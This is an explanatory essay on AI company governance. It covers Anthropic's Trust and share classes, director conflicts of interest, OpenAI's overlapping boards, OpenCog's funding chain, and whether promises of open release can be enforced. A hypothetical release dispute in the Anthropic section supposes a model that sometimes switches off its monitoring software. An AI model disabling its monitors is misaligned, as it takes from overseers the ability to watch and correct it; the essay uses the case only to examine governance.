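The Trust has always had a "failsafe" that lets others change it. Before the listing, stockholders could do so with a large enough supermajority, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the threshold rose as the Trust gained power. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, one of the two routes from November 2025 required 85 per cent of the voting power, while the other depended on the founders' shares. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust's role, a power Fortune called a "kill switch".

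Anthropic then rewrote its charter. On 7 October 2026, loops found no provision in the new version that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

The structure created for the listing gives employees a role. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections, and Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A majority of the founders would first have to agree, and then enough employees would have to support them. A few founders who quarrel with the Trust therefore cannot overrule it alone, and public investors cannot use the Class E votes to remove it.

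The protection is weaker if the whole company turns against the Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, over 90 per cent of employees sided with Altman against the directors. Anthropic's staff might be more willing to support a decision made for safety, but many own shares that would lose value if a major release were stopped.

### One disputed release, vote by vote

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that could earn $10 billion in its first three months. An outside tester finds the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The Trust's four directors want to delay the release three months to fix this. The three directors elected by the founders want to release the model now with extra monitoring, because a rival is about to launch its own.

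The board votes four to three to wait, and the chief executive has to comply. This result depends on all four Trust seats being filled, but loops found one vacant in October. With three Trust directors, the vote would be three to three. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so Amodei could release the model if that rule still applied. The trustees could prevent this by filling the seat before the vote.

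Suppose one of the Trust's directors changes sides and the board votes four to three for release. The trustees can remove that director, elect another and ask for a new vote, but this may take weeks. Anthropic could not undo any harm done in the meantime. It could still withdraw a closed model from its service, but it could not recall copies of published weights.

Investors who lost the first vote might propose a shareholder resolution to release the model. If every Class A vote supported it and the founders opposed it, it would lose by 49.9 to 50.1 per cent. If the founders had no majority for or against it and 80 per cent of Class A votes supported release, the Class F votes would be split in the same proportion, and the resolution would pass with 80 per cent. But in Delaware the board runs the company, and a shareholder resolution on a product release is normally not binding. The founders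 could replace the three directors they elect, but those directors already agree with them.

An investor with $2 million in shares could also sue, arguing that the board had given too little weight to profit or, after a release, to humanity. Either suit would probably fail if the directors had read the test results, discussed the costs and recorded their reasons.

The Trust therefore gets its way if its four directors agree and the founders accept the result. The founders could still ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. That would be a drastic response to a three-month delay and might frighten customers and regulators, but it would become more tempting if the Trust kept blocking releases while rivals gained ground.

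### Capital, speed and pay in shares

Anthropic raised more than 600 times as much in its listing as OpenAI's charity received in gifts during its first years. It needed the money for computing, on which it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, according to the amended registration statement of 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is eleven times what it raised in the listing, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion. Donors are unlikely to provide sums this large.

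Companies can also move faster because they don't need a tax authority to approve their purpose, a sponsor to agree to an expense or a university personnel office to match a job to a pay scale. Anthropic could raise tens of billions of dollars less than four weeks after its public registration statement, although the preparation took much longer.

Shares also help companies hire. A charity can pay high salaries, but a company can also offer shares that may become worth many times the salary. At the closing price on the first day of trading, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $23 billion. Smaller stakes help a company keep engineers whom rivals want to hire.

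Founder control does not seem to deter investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on better terms, so these returns do not show that unequal votes improve companies.

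### Bostrom's case for widely held shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a company with public shareholders might also spread AGI's benefits further than a government project would. He proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people, pension funds and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or impose special taxes. Bostrom thinks the present system already resembles this model and that governments should move closer to it.

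Bostrom argues that foreign ownership would help keep peace between states. If China or India owned part of a leading American AGI company, it would share in the company's success and have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Powerful people who owned shares would also have a reason to defend everyone's property rights. Bostrom considers such rights more dependable than a new institution designed in a hurry, and he doubts that major powers would agree in time to a more equal project run by the United Nations.

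He also compares inequality under his model with inequality under a US government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they shared a national AGI project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be

1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96

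Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. That distribution is extremely unequal, but slightly less so than under his version of a national project. He adds that many governments would tax shareholders' gains and spend the money on people who own no shares.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that a national project would give foreigners nothing. If the United States distributed a fraction *g* of the benefits equally among everyone in the world, including Americans, and kept the rest for its own citizens, the coefficient would be 0.958 × (1 − *g*). Sharing only 5 per cent this way would reduce it to 0.91, the middle of Bostrom's range. His estimate also covers shares in general, but ownership of a few AI companies could be more concentrated. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, have about a tenth of its shares.

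Someone who bought Anthropic at its listing gains only if the company becomes worth more than about $1.5 trillion, because the gains up to that point went to earlier investors. Bostrom's model would do more for ordinary savers if companies listed earlier or gave large stakes to charities, as Anthropic did with its Public Benefit Fund.

Public shares may also spread profits without spreading control. Bostrom allows for several classes of shares but wants both profits and votes widely distributed. Anthropic's public investors can share in the profits, but they cannot outvote a united group of founders or choose most of the board.

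Bostrom sees the public benefit corporation as a useful addition because its charter gives directors more room to sacrifice profit. He suggests that foreign governments could sue if the company neglected its mission. In Delaware, they would first need to buy enough shares to sue, and the court would then judge the directors as leniently as it would in any other shareholder's suit.

### Why a stated purpose is hard to enforce

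A purpose as broad as "the long-term benefit of humanity" could justify almost any serious business plan. Anthropic could say that releasing a model quickly helps humanity by speeding up medical research, or that delaying it helps by reducing risk. A court would struggle to find a breach in either case. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

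A narrower purpose would be easier to enforce. If a charter required the company to spend a tenth of its revenue on safety research, a shareholder could check the accounts. But companies avoid such commitments because they cannot predict what they will need in ten years. That uncertainty makes a broad purpose attractive even to directors who sincerely intend to pursue it.

Few shareholders who qualify to sue have a reason to do so. A successful case may make the company safer but lower its share price, so the investor would lose money for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. An investor who wants more profit has a stronger financial motive to sue. A charity could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares to qualify, but its legal bills could easily exceed that sum.

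Anthropic tries to solve this by giving the Trust votes, which it can use without going to court. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when commercial interests conflict with the mission, and recalls how quickly OpenAI's directors lost in 2023. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* calls a company's gradual move away from its founding aims "drift", and suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially by 2023. Drift is especially hard for a trust to stop, because each step may look too minor to justify replacing a director.

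The Trust protects Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation better than the default rule would. If the charter requires only a simple majority, the founders' 50.1 per cent would be enough for shareholders to approve ending that status. But the directors have to propose the change first, and the Trust elects most of them. KSL notes that even if an outsider gained control of the Trust's share, directors would still have to follow the charter's terms on public benefit.

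### Whether different structures lead to the same goals

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), the law professor Maroussia Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to examine whether a company's legal structure affects what it does. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published the comparison on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. All three companies say they want to benefit humanity, but Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company, while OpenAI has changed its form and Anthropic has its Trust. Lévesque can therefore compare the companies with one another and OpenAI with itself at different periods. She describes the structures, then assesses the companies' practices and examines ways to enforce their missions.

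Lévesque finds that the companies differ in structure but all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favour of financial interests. "Any" seems too strong, because OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models, according to its chair's testimony, and a delay normally costs money. Such exceptions are still compatible with a weaker version of her finding, that the companies usually put commercial aims first.

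Her explanation starts with the rising cost of training and running AI systems, which forces companies to attract investors, who expect a return. OpenAI fits this account well, because it changed its legal form twice when it needed more money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it too had a reason to please investors before its listing.

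Google is harder to explain this way, because it paid for much of its AI research from advertising profits, without raising money from new investors, and still made commercial products. Its owners' interest in profit is enough to explain that. DeepMind, the AI company Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to negotiate a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. Because DeepMind depended on Google's money, its case does not fully separate the effect of needing capital from the effect of being controlled by owners.

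Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed and still had $131 billion. That was enough for a company concerned only with survival to slow down for a while, though Anthropic's computing commitments would have made a long pause expensive. Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. Even a company with no investors would face this competitive pressure if its leaders believed they had to stay at the front to influence how AGI develops.

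Lévesque's choice of companies also affects the result, because all three are leaders in a field where leading costs tens of billions of dollars. A developer that refused commercial money would probably have fallen behind and been left out of the comparison, so similar behaviour among these three does not show that every legal form leads to it. A well-funded public laboratory at the frontier would provide a better test, but in 2025 Bostrom knew of none run by a national government or an international organisation.

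## Founders and directors who sit on several boards

A charity that controls a company does so by choosing the company's directors, and it often appoints members of its own board, so the two boards overlap. In small AGI projects, the boards overlap because the same founder runs both the charity that takes the donations and the company that does the work. Overlapping boards are legal and common, but they become a problem when the two organisations make a deal with each other or have different interests, because the shared director then owes loyalty to both.

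### What a director must do when a deal has two sides

Suppose a director of an AI charity also owns a software company, and the charity is considering paying that company $100,000 to build a training tool. The duty of loyalty allows this kind of deal, called a related-party transaction, but the director must tell the rest of the board about the stake and anything else that bears on the price (disclosure), then stay out of the discussion and the vote (recusal). The other directors compare offers and decide. Courts will usually uphold the deal if informed directors with no stake approved it or if the terms were fair.

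Someone who sits on two boards owes a duty of loyalty to each organisation, even if they own no part of either and stand to gain no money. The best-known Delaware case is *Weinberger v. UOP*, from 1983. The Signal Companies owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two people who sat on both boards used UOP's figures to calculate that the purchase would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24 a share. They never showed this study to UOP's other directors, who agreed to $21. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the deal was unfair and that a person who is a director of two companies owes full loyalty to each.

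A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary rarely has this problem, because the subsidiary has no other shareholders and its directors can run it for the parent. OpenAI's charity owns only about a quarter of OpenAI's company, so that company has other shareholders.

### California's limits, penalty taxes and public filings

California has tighter rules for charities incorporated there. If a director has a material financial interest in a deal with the charity, a court can undo the deal or make the director repay the charity, unless the attorney general or a court approved it or the board met four conditions:

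- the charity made the deal for its own benefit;
- the terms were fair and reasonable to the charity;
- a majority of all the directors in office approved it beforehand, knowing the facts and without counting the interested director's vote;
- the board looked into alternatives and concluded that it could not reasonably get better terms.

On a board of five with one interested member, three of the other four must approve the deal. A milder rule applies when a director's only connection to the deal is a seat on both boards. The deal stands if the board knew about the second seat and approved it with enough votes without that director's, or if the terms were just and reasonable.

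California also limits paid directors. At most 49 per cent of a charity's board may be people whom the charity has paid in the past twelve months for work other than serving as a director, or their close relatives, so a board of five can include two members of staff. Because the limit applies to pay from the charity itself, a founder who draws a salary from a company that the charity funds might not count towards it. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, so these board rules do not directly govern it.

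Under federal tax law, if a public charity pays an insider more than it gets in return, the difference is an "excess benefit". Insiders include directors, senior managers, their families and companies in which they hold more than 35 per cent. If the $100,000 training tool was worth only $60,000, the excess is $40,000. The director must repay that with interest and owes a tax of 25 per cent, or $10,000. A director who doesn't repay in time owes a second tax of 200 per cent, or $80,000. Fellow directors who knowingly approved the deal can owe another 10 per cent between them.

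A board can protect itself by having directors with no stake in a deal with an insider approve the price beforehand, compare it with prices elsewhere and write down their reasons at the time. The tax authority then presumes that the price was fair. Private foundations face stricter rules, which ban most deals with insiders even at a fair price. The OpenAI Foundation still counts as a public charity, as Aprill explains, so the milder rules apply to it.

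Larger US charities also file a yearly return, Form 990, which anyone can read. They must state how many directors are independent, whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, and which directors have family or business ties with one another. They also list the companies they control and any loans, grants and larger business deals with insiders. But a charity with yearly receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can file a shorter form that leaves out much of this. A small AGI charity may well fall below both limits.

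### One founder along OpenCog's chain of funding

Goertzel held positions at several of the organisations that developed or paid for OpenCog. An undated biography from World Transformed lists him as chief executive of Novamente, chairman of the charity Humanity+ and leader of projects at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Google Play's *Ben Goertzel*, also undated, lists him as chairman of Novamente, vice chair of Humanity+ and leader of the OpenCog Foundation.

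From 2010, several of these organisations were linked by a single chain of payments. OpenCog (2011) described it in an interim report on its first Hong Kong project, an AI character that would learn to build things in a Minecraft-inspired video game. The government's share in the table is derived from Novamente's 10 per cent.

| Payment | Amount in US$ | Goertzel's position |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's foundation to Humanity+ | 20,000 | On the receiving side |
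| Humanity+ to Novamente | 20,000 | On both sides |
| Novamente to the university project, as industry sponsor | about 40,000 in two halves, the first from the gift | On the paying side |
| Hong Kong government to the university project | about 360,000 | None at the government |

The money went mainly on salaries for a team leader with a doctorate in AI, three other AI programmers, a game programmer and an artist. They were to produce an open-source toolkit. Gino Yu was principal investigator of the 2013–14 project. Goertzel described himself as its lead corporate sponsor and "very hands-on" in directing the research, according to LittleSis' *Funded by Ben Goertzel*. The project also received two humanoid robots from Hanson, according to LittleSis' *Funder humanoid robots Hong Kong Innovation And Technology Fund*. Goertzel was Hanson Robotics' chief scientist during the 2010s.

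The donor was Jeffrey Epstein, a financier with a 2008 conviction for sex offences. Goertzel writes in *Goertzel vs Epstein* that he deeply regrets the contact and should have looked into Epstein's background. Mycroft, in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, reported the South China Morning Post's review of nearly 800 pages of the released files in February 2026. The newspaper found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

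### Two counts of the same gifts

According to Mycroft, the donor gave at least US$113,000 to support OpenCog between 2010 and 2015, which helped to secure at least HK$8.9 million (about US$1.14 million) in government grants. Goertzel gives a total of about $360,000 for the donor's support, but that covers some seventeen years and includes $100,000 for a research fellowship at the University of New Mexico in 2001, six months' work on a book, and drinks and snacks at a conference.

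The two counts are closer for Hong Kong alone. Goertzel labels three gifts as matching money for government grants: $20,000 in 2013, $45,000 in 2014 and $35,000 in 2015. With $10,000 through Humanity+ in 2011, they total $110,000. His list leaves out the $20,000 behind the first project's opening payment. He warns that he rebuilt the list mostly from the released emails and may have some details wrong.

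He writes in his summary that about $100,000 of the total came after the donor's 2008 sentencing, but the items on the list dated 2009 or later add up to about $260,000. He may have been counting only the three matching gifts, which total $100,000.

### What the chain made cheap

The Hong Kong government paid nine dollars for every dollar from the sponsor, so a $20,000 gift brought in $180,000 of public money. Few donors to AI research get that much for their money. The sponsor's share of all three projects would have been

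US$1.14 million ÷ 9 = about US$127,000

The donor's US$113,000 would have covered nearly 90% of that. Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026) reports that the whole sum passed through Humanity+ to Novamente. If so, Novamente could sponsor three university projects with very little of its own money. The grants would have paid for about 18 months of the later toddler project, when hardly anyone would fund AGI research.

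Goertzel's several roles made OpenCog easier to fund. He did not have to persuade an unrelated company to sponsor work that would be given away, or wait for a grant from a charity unfamiliar with the project.

### The missing independent checks

Goertzel was poorly placed to investigate a donor whose money he urgently needed. In May 2011 the first project learned that Novamente's second $20,000 was due that month instead of in September. In *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc*, Goertzel (2013) told the donor that he would otherwise have to cash in his small pension to pay the 10 per cent. He now says that he believed the donor's account of the conviction and was reassured that eminent scientists had stayed in touch with the donor.

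Humanity+ was the natural source of a second opinion on the gift, because it was the legal recipient and its other directors did not depend on the grant for their research. Yeni Şafak describes only one pause, in 2015, when an assistant on the donor's side held back a payment because of new publicity about the offences. The donor released it later that day.

The transfer from Humanity+ to Novamente needed a separate check because Goertzel had a leading role in both. It was not necessarily improper. If Novamente passed on all the money, it kept no excess benefit, though its owner gained a team whose research he helped to direct. Neither OpenCog's interim report nor Goertzel's statement describes a vote by Humanity+'s other directors, so it is unclear from these documents whether anyone without a stake approved the transfer.

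The government's 10 per cent rule should have provided a third check. Such a rule normally tests whether a business thinks the research is worth some of its own money, but the test means little if the business is spending a gift. Goertzel's 2013 email describes the rule as a demand for private donations, and the fund may not have cared where the money came from. But if the fund treated Novamente's payment as a sign of commercial interest, no independent company had actually judged the research worth paying for.

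Fixing these problems would have taken a few hours. A Humanity+ director who wasn't involved in OpenCog could have looked into the donor and approved the transfer in writing, and the grant application could have named the donor who funded the sponsor's share.

### OpenAI's two boards in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's company share nine directors:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards;
- Sam Altman, the company's chief executive;
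- Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman;
- David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY.

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, which has eleven members. Both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation announced that Vélez and Vince would join both boards, which would bring the overlap to nine of ten. Christiano's appointment on 9 September made it nine of eleven.

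The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to add a second director who would serve only the Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice asked for at least two such directors, including the chair of the safety committee. The California Attorney General's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. OpenAI had said that a Foundation director would switch to serving only the Foundation, which would have reduced the number of shared directors by one. It recruited Christiano instead, so the number stayed at nine. Even OpenAI's critics count the requirement as met, though "current" could strictly mean someone already on the board in 2025.

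Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal does not restrict his work on the Foundation's board.

In their October 2026 *OpenAI Report Card*, campaigners judged that OpenAI had "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". They call the board overwhelmingly conflicted and suspect that Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. That motive is hard to prove either way, but their arithmetic on board votes is sound. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, dismissing a director of the company takes six votes,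 and at least four of them must come from people who serve on the company's board with that director.

Recusal also helps little when so many directors have a conflict. It works well for one or two, but if nine of eleven leave the room, the two who remain are normally too few to act as a board. Since 2025, Delaware law has let a mostly conflicted board refer a deal to a committee of at least two directors without a conflict. With Christiano's arrival, the Foundation has exactly two directors who do not also serve the company.

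The two states also require the shared directors to take yearly training on their duties to each organisation. Under the California agreement, the trainers are outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer, who works for one of the two organisations whose claims the directors are learning to keep separate.

### Directors' own investments

A director can have a conflict without sitting on two boards. The *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of a pattern of self-dealing, which is the campaigners' term, and gives these examples:

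- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the 2025 agreement, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in Cerebras;
- OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion;
- Taylor runs Sierra, a company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Not For Private Gain adds that the two newest shared directors run Nubank and BNY, banks that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

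None of these ties is a breach in itself. That depends on whether the person disclosed the stake and stayed out of the decision, and whether the terms were fair. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot check. The customer relationships seem the least serious, since a bank that buys AI services wants good service at a low price and gains little from steering OpenAI's strategy. A personal stake worth $1.7 billion in a possible supplier is much harder to disregard.

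It is also unclear whether the tax on excess benefits applies to Cerebras's agreement, which is with the company rather than the charity. The tax covers benefits that a charity provides through an entity it controls, but for a company with shares, control means owning more than half the shares by vote or value. The Foundation owns about 26 per cent by value and alone appoints the directors, and lawyers could dispute whether that amounts to control. A shareholder's suit for breach of loyalty may be a more practical remedy.

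### Decisions that divide the Foundation from the company

Some of the hardest choices for a shared director involve no personal gain. *Not For Private Gain* identifies several ways the charity's mission and the shareholders' interests may conflict, and the table adds two more: free support and the sale of the Foundation's shares.

| Decision | What the Foundation may want | What other shareholders may want |
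|---|---|---|
| Release of a risky model | A delay, even if a rival gets ahead | Early sales |
| Free staff and computing for the Foundation | Enough to check the company's work | As little as possible |
| Grants for AI safety | Research that may expose faults in OpenAI's models | Projects that help OpenAI's reputation or teach people to use ChatGPT |
| Lobbying | Rules that protect the public | Rules that cost OpenAI little |
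| Sale of the Foundation's shares | Early sales, to pay for grants and spread its risk | No large sales that push down the price |
| Dismissal of a company director | Removal of anyone who neglects the mission | Directors who raise profits |

On safety questions, the 2025 agreement obliges the company's directors to consider only the mission, so a director who sits on both boards has the same legal duty on each. The duties differ on other questions. If the company gives the Foundation $1 million of free staff time, for example, the Foundation bears about $260,000 of the cost as a shareholder and the other owners bear $740,000. A director who serves only the Foundation should press for whatever help the mission needs, but a shared director must also consider the other owners.

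A proposal from OpenAI in 2026 shows how much can depend on such a decision. It suggested that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5 per cent stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not clarified whether its contribution would consist of new shares or existing ones, perhaps the Foundation's. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the two methods would cost the Foundation very different amounts:

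new shares: 5% × $130 billion = $6.5 billion

the Foundation's own shares: 5% × $500 billion = $25 billion

The second method would save the other shareholders $18.5 billion. Nine of the people who would approve it for the Foundation also owe loyalty to the company that would benefit.

In a smaller example from June 2026, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a charity that helps workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company funds. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid. If so, the Foundation's gift saved its shareholders money. If not, the Foundation simply made a grant to a reasonable cause.

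### One set of directors or two

OpenAI says it shares directors to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and "to avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit. Two separate boards could adopt rival strategies, and if the company defied the Foundation, the Foundation's only strong response would be to dismiss the company's directors, which might set off another crisis like that of 2023. Sharing directors also avoids having to recruit and brief a second set of people. Most importantly, shared directors know what the company is doing. A charity board that relied on quarterly presentations from managers would find out about a dangerous training run only if a manager chose to mention it.

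The observer seats weaken the last argument, because Kolter is as well informed as the company's directors but has no director's duties to its shareholders. The Foundation could give its other directors the same access and remove their votes on the company's board. It would then need to recruit new company directors, but the expense would be modest for a charity with $167 billion.

Not For Private Gain bases its case for separation mainly on human weakness. The directors must know at every moment which organisation they are acting for, and the group doubts that even conscientious people can do this consistently. If they gradually come to favour the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss directors would mainly protect their own positions against large shareholders such as Microsoft. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI was considering such voting rights for the charity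 in early 2025, partly to defend against a hostile takeover.

Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial gives this worry some support. He chairs the charity, whose committee can stop a release, but when asked whether it had its own staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the company employs the researchers.

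Kolter's committee has delayed models, so shared directors have not made oversight impossible. But the delays are better evidence for separate directors than for shared ones, because Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. Any committee member other than Kolter and Christiano must also be a director of the company.

Separate boards would not remove every conflict of interest. The Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), so nearly all its wealth now depends on OpenAI's share price. Even a director who isn't on the company's board knows that a long delay could reduce the money available for medical research. Selling shares gradually would ease that pressure, but selling them quickly would require a board willing to disappoint the company's other owners.

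OpenAI could keep most of the benefits of shared directors by separating only the decisions on which the charity's and the company's interests conflict. The full board could still handle ordinary business, while Kolter and Christiano, with their own lawyer, decided on the company's support for the charity, share sales and any deal between the two organizations. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the charity's board has its own lawyer. But two people are very few for this work. Both already serve on the safety committee and have other jobs, and if either had a conflict over a deal, only one director would be left to decide it.

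## What makes a promise of open release binding

The directors who promise open release are often not the ones who have to keep the promise. By the time a model is valuable, the board may have new members and be under pressure from investors. Whether the promise is kept then depends on whether anyone outside the board can enforce it. The table ranks eight ways to make such a promise, from strongest to weakest, under the usual US rules.

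| Device | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Does it cover the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence on released work | Anyone with a copy, as a defence if the owner sues | The owner, or whoever buys the copyright | No |
| Copyleft licence | The copyright holders | Anyone else who distributes a modified version | Yes, unless the sole owner writes it |
| Copyleft code with many copyright holders | Each contributor | Anyone who tries to close the code, including its founder | Yes, while it contains the contributors' code |
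| Ownership by a foundation | The foundation, and contributors who have a contract with it | Companies that use the code; the foundation itself under such a contract | Only versions the foundation controls |
| Condition in a grant | The funder | The recipient | Only work the grant pays for |
| Words in a charity's charter | The attorney general, sometimes a director | The charity and its directors | Yes, until the directors change the words |
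| Statement to the tax authority | The tax authority | The charity | Weakly, since the charity can report new plans |
| Public announcement | Usually nobody | Nobody | No |

The strongest way to make a promise of open release binding protects only work that is already public. A charter can cover everything an organisation will ever make, but the directors can usually rewrite it.

### Novamente's code under an open licence

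In 2008, Novamente released code from its previously private AI software as OpenCog, under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). The permission this licence grants is "irrevocable provided the stated conditions are met". If Novamente closed down or sold its copyright, people could still run, change and share the 2008 code. A buyer would take the copyright with the licence attached.

The licence did not oblige Novamente to publish anything it wrote afterwards. A company that owns all its code can release the next version under any terms it likes. The database company Redis did this in March 2024, when it moved new versions to more restrictive licences. Within days, former contributors started a rival project, Valkey, from the last open version, but they had no right to Redis's new work.

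The AGPL is a copyleft licence, so anyone who distributes a modified version of the software must publish its source code under the same licence. It extends this requirement to anyone who offers a modified version as an online service, so a rival could not improve OpenCog in secret and sell access to the result. But Novamente did not need a licence to use its own code, so it could still have built a closed product from it.

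Novamente's freedom to close the code shrank as other people added to it. OpenCog's files carry copyright notices from Novamente, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the OpenCog Foundation and individual programmers. Novamente would have needed permission from each of the others to close a version containing their work, or would have had to rewrite their parts. Getting permission can take years. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took more than four years to get its contributors' consent to a licence change. Many companies avoid the problem by asking contributors to sign an agreement that lets the company change the licence alone. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, also remove most of the protection against closure, because they let anyone build a closed product from the code.

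Copyleft also does not stop a team from starting a new system under a different licence. OpenCog's developers later began a new system, Hyperon, under the MIT licence. They chose to keep it open, but the AGPL on the old code did not require them to.

Copyleft licences and shared copyright ownership protect open release less well for model weights than for software. One developer usually trains the whole model, so there are no outside copyright holders who could block a change of licence. It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, since a training process produces them, not a person. If it does not, a copyleft licence may bind only people who agreed to it as a contract.

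### Foundations and funders

A foundation that owns the code can refuse to sell it to a company that wants to make it proprietary, but the foundation's directors may change their minds. To guard against this, the Free Software Foundation contractually promises programmers who sign their copyright over to it that it will distribute their work, and anything it bases on that work, only on free terms. The promise binds future boards, and each programmer can enforce it. Few AI projects without outside contributors could copy this arrangement, but a foundation could make the same promise to its donors.

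A funder can make open release a condition of a grant. NLnet, a Dutch foundation, requires the software it funds to carry a free licence and pays as developers complete agreed stages of the work, so a developer who keeps the code private does not get the next payment. Goertzel and Yu's donors could likewise have made each instalment for the toddler project depend on published code.

A donor's condition that a model be released openly applies only to the work the donation pays for, unless the agreement also covers later work based on that model. Without such a term, the donor has no claim on a successor that investors pay for. A donor who wins in court may also get only a refund, and a company with a valuable model would gladly repay a few million dollars to keep its weights private.

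### OpenAI's founding papers and early emails

OpenAI made its strongest early promise of open release in its certificate of incorporation, the charity's legal charter, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The copy in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California commits the charity to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" requires only an attempt. "When applicable" doesn't specify who decides or on what grounds, so OpenAI could argue that the promise never covered a release it considered harmful.

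The certificate also dedicated the charity's property "irrevocably" to its stated purposes. But under the bylaws, the directors were the charity's only members, and the members voted on changes to the certificate. A board of one to seven directors could therefore change the promise that bound them.

On 23 April 2020, OpenAI's charity adopted a new purpose: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It would now "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable, rather than "open source" it. Offering a free chatbot counts as distributing the technology, but not as open-sourcing it. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers cite free access to ChatGPT as a way of delivering on the mission.

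A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations argued in *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the change was illegal and that OpenAI could not use money donated under the old wording, or products developed with it, for the new purpose. The coalition conceded that open-source AI raises real concerns but thought OpenAI had made the change to maximise profit. OpenAI replied that the charity had transferred assets to its company in 2019 at an independently assessed fair value and that nobody had diverted them to private use. This reply answers a complaint about lost money better than one about a broken promise to publish.

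Courts sometimes hold charities to the original wording of their articles. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, former OpenAI staff and others, cites *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a California case about a charity that leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics. The court held that the charity's articles committed it to running a hospital, however useful the clinics might be. A commitment to "operate a hospital" is much easier to enforce than one to "seek to open source when applicable". Even if the coalition behind the letter won, its argument would apply most clearly to work that donations paid for before 2019, much of which OpenAI had already published.

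The attorney general can also decide not to act. Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office did not see how the case served the state's public interest. A jury later found that Musk had sued too late (Tabios), so no court has decided what "when applicable" required.

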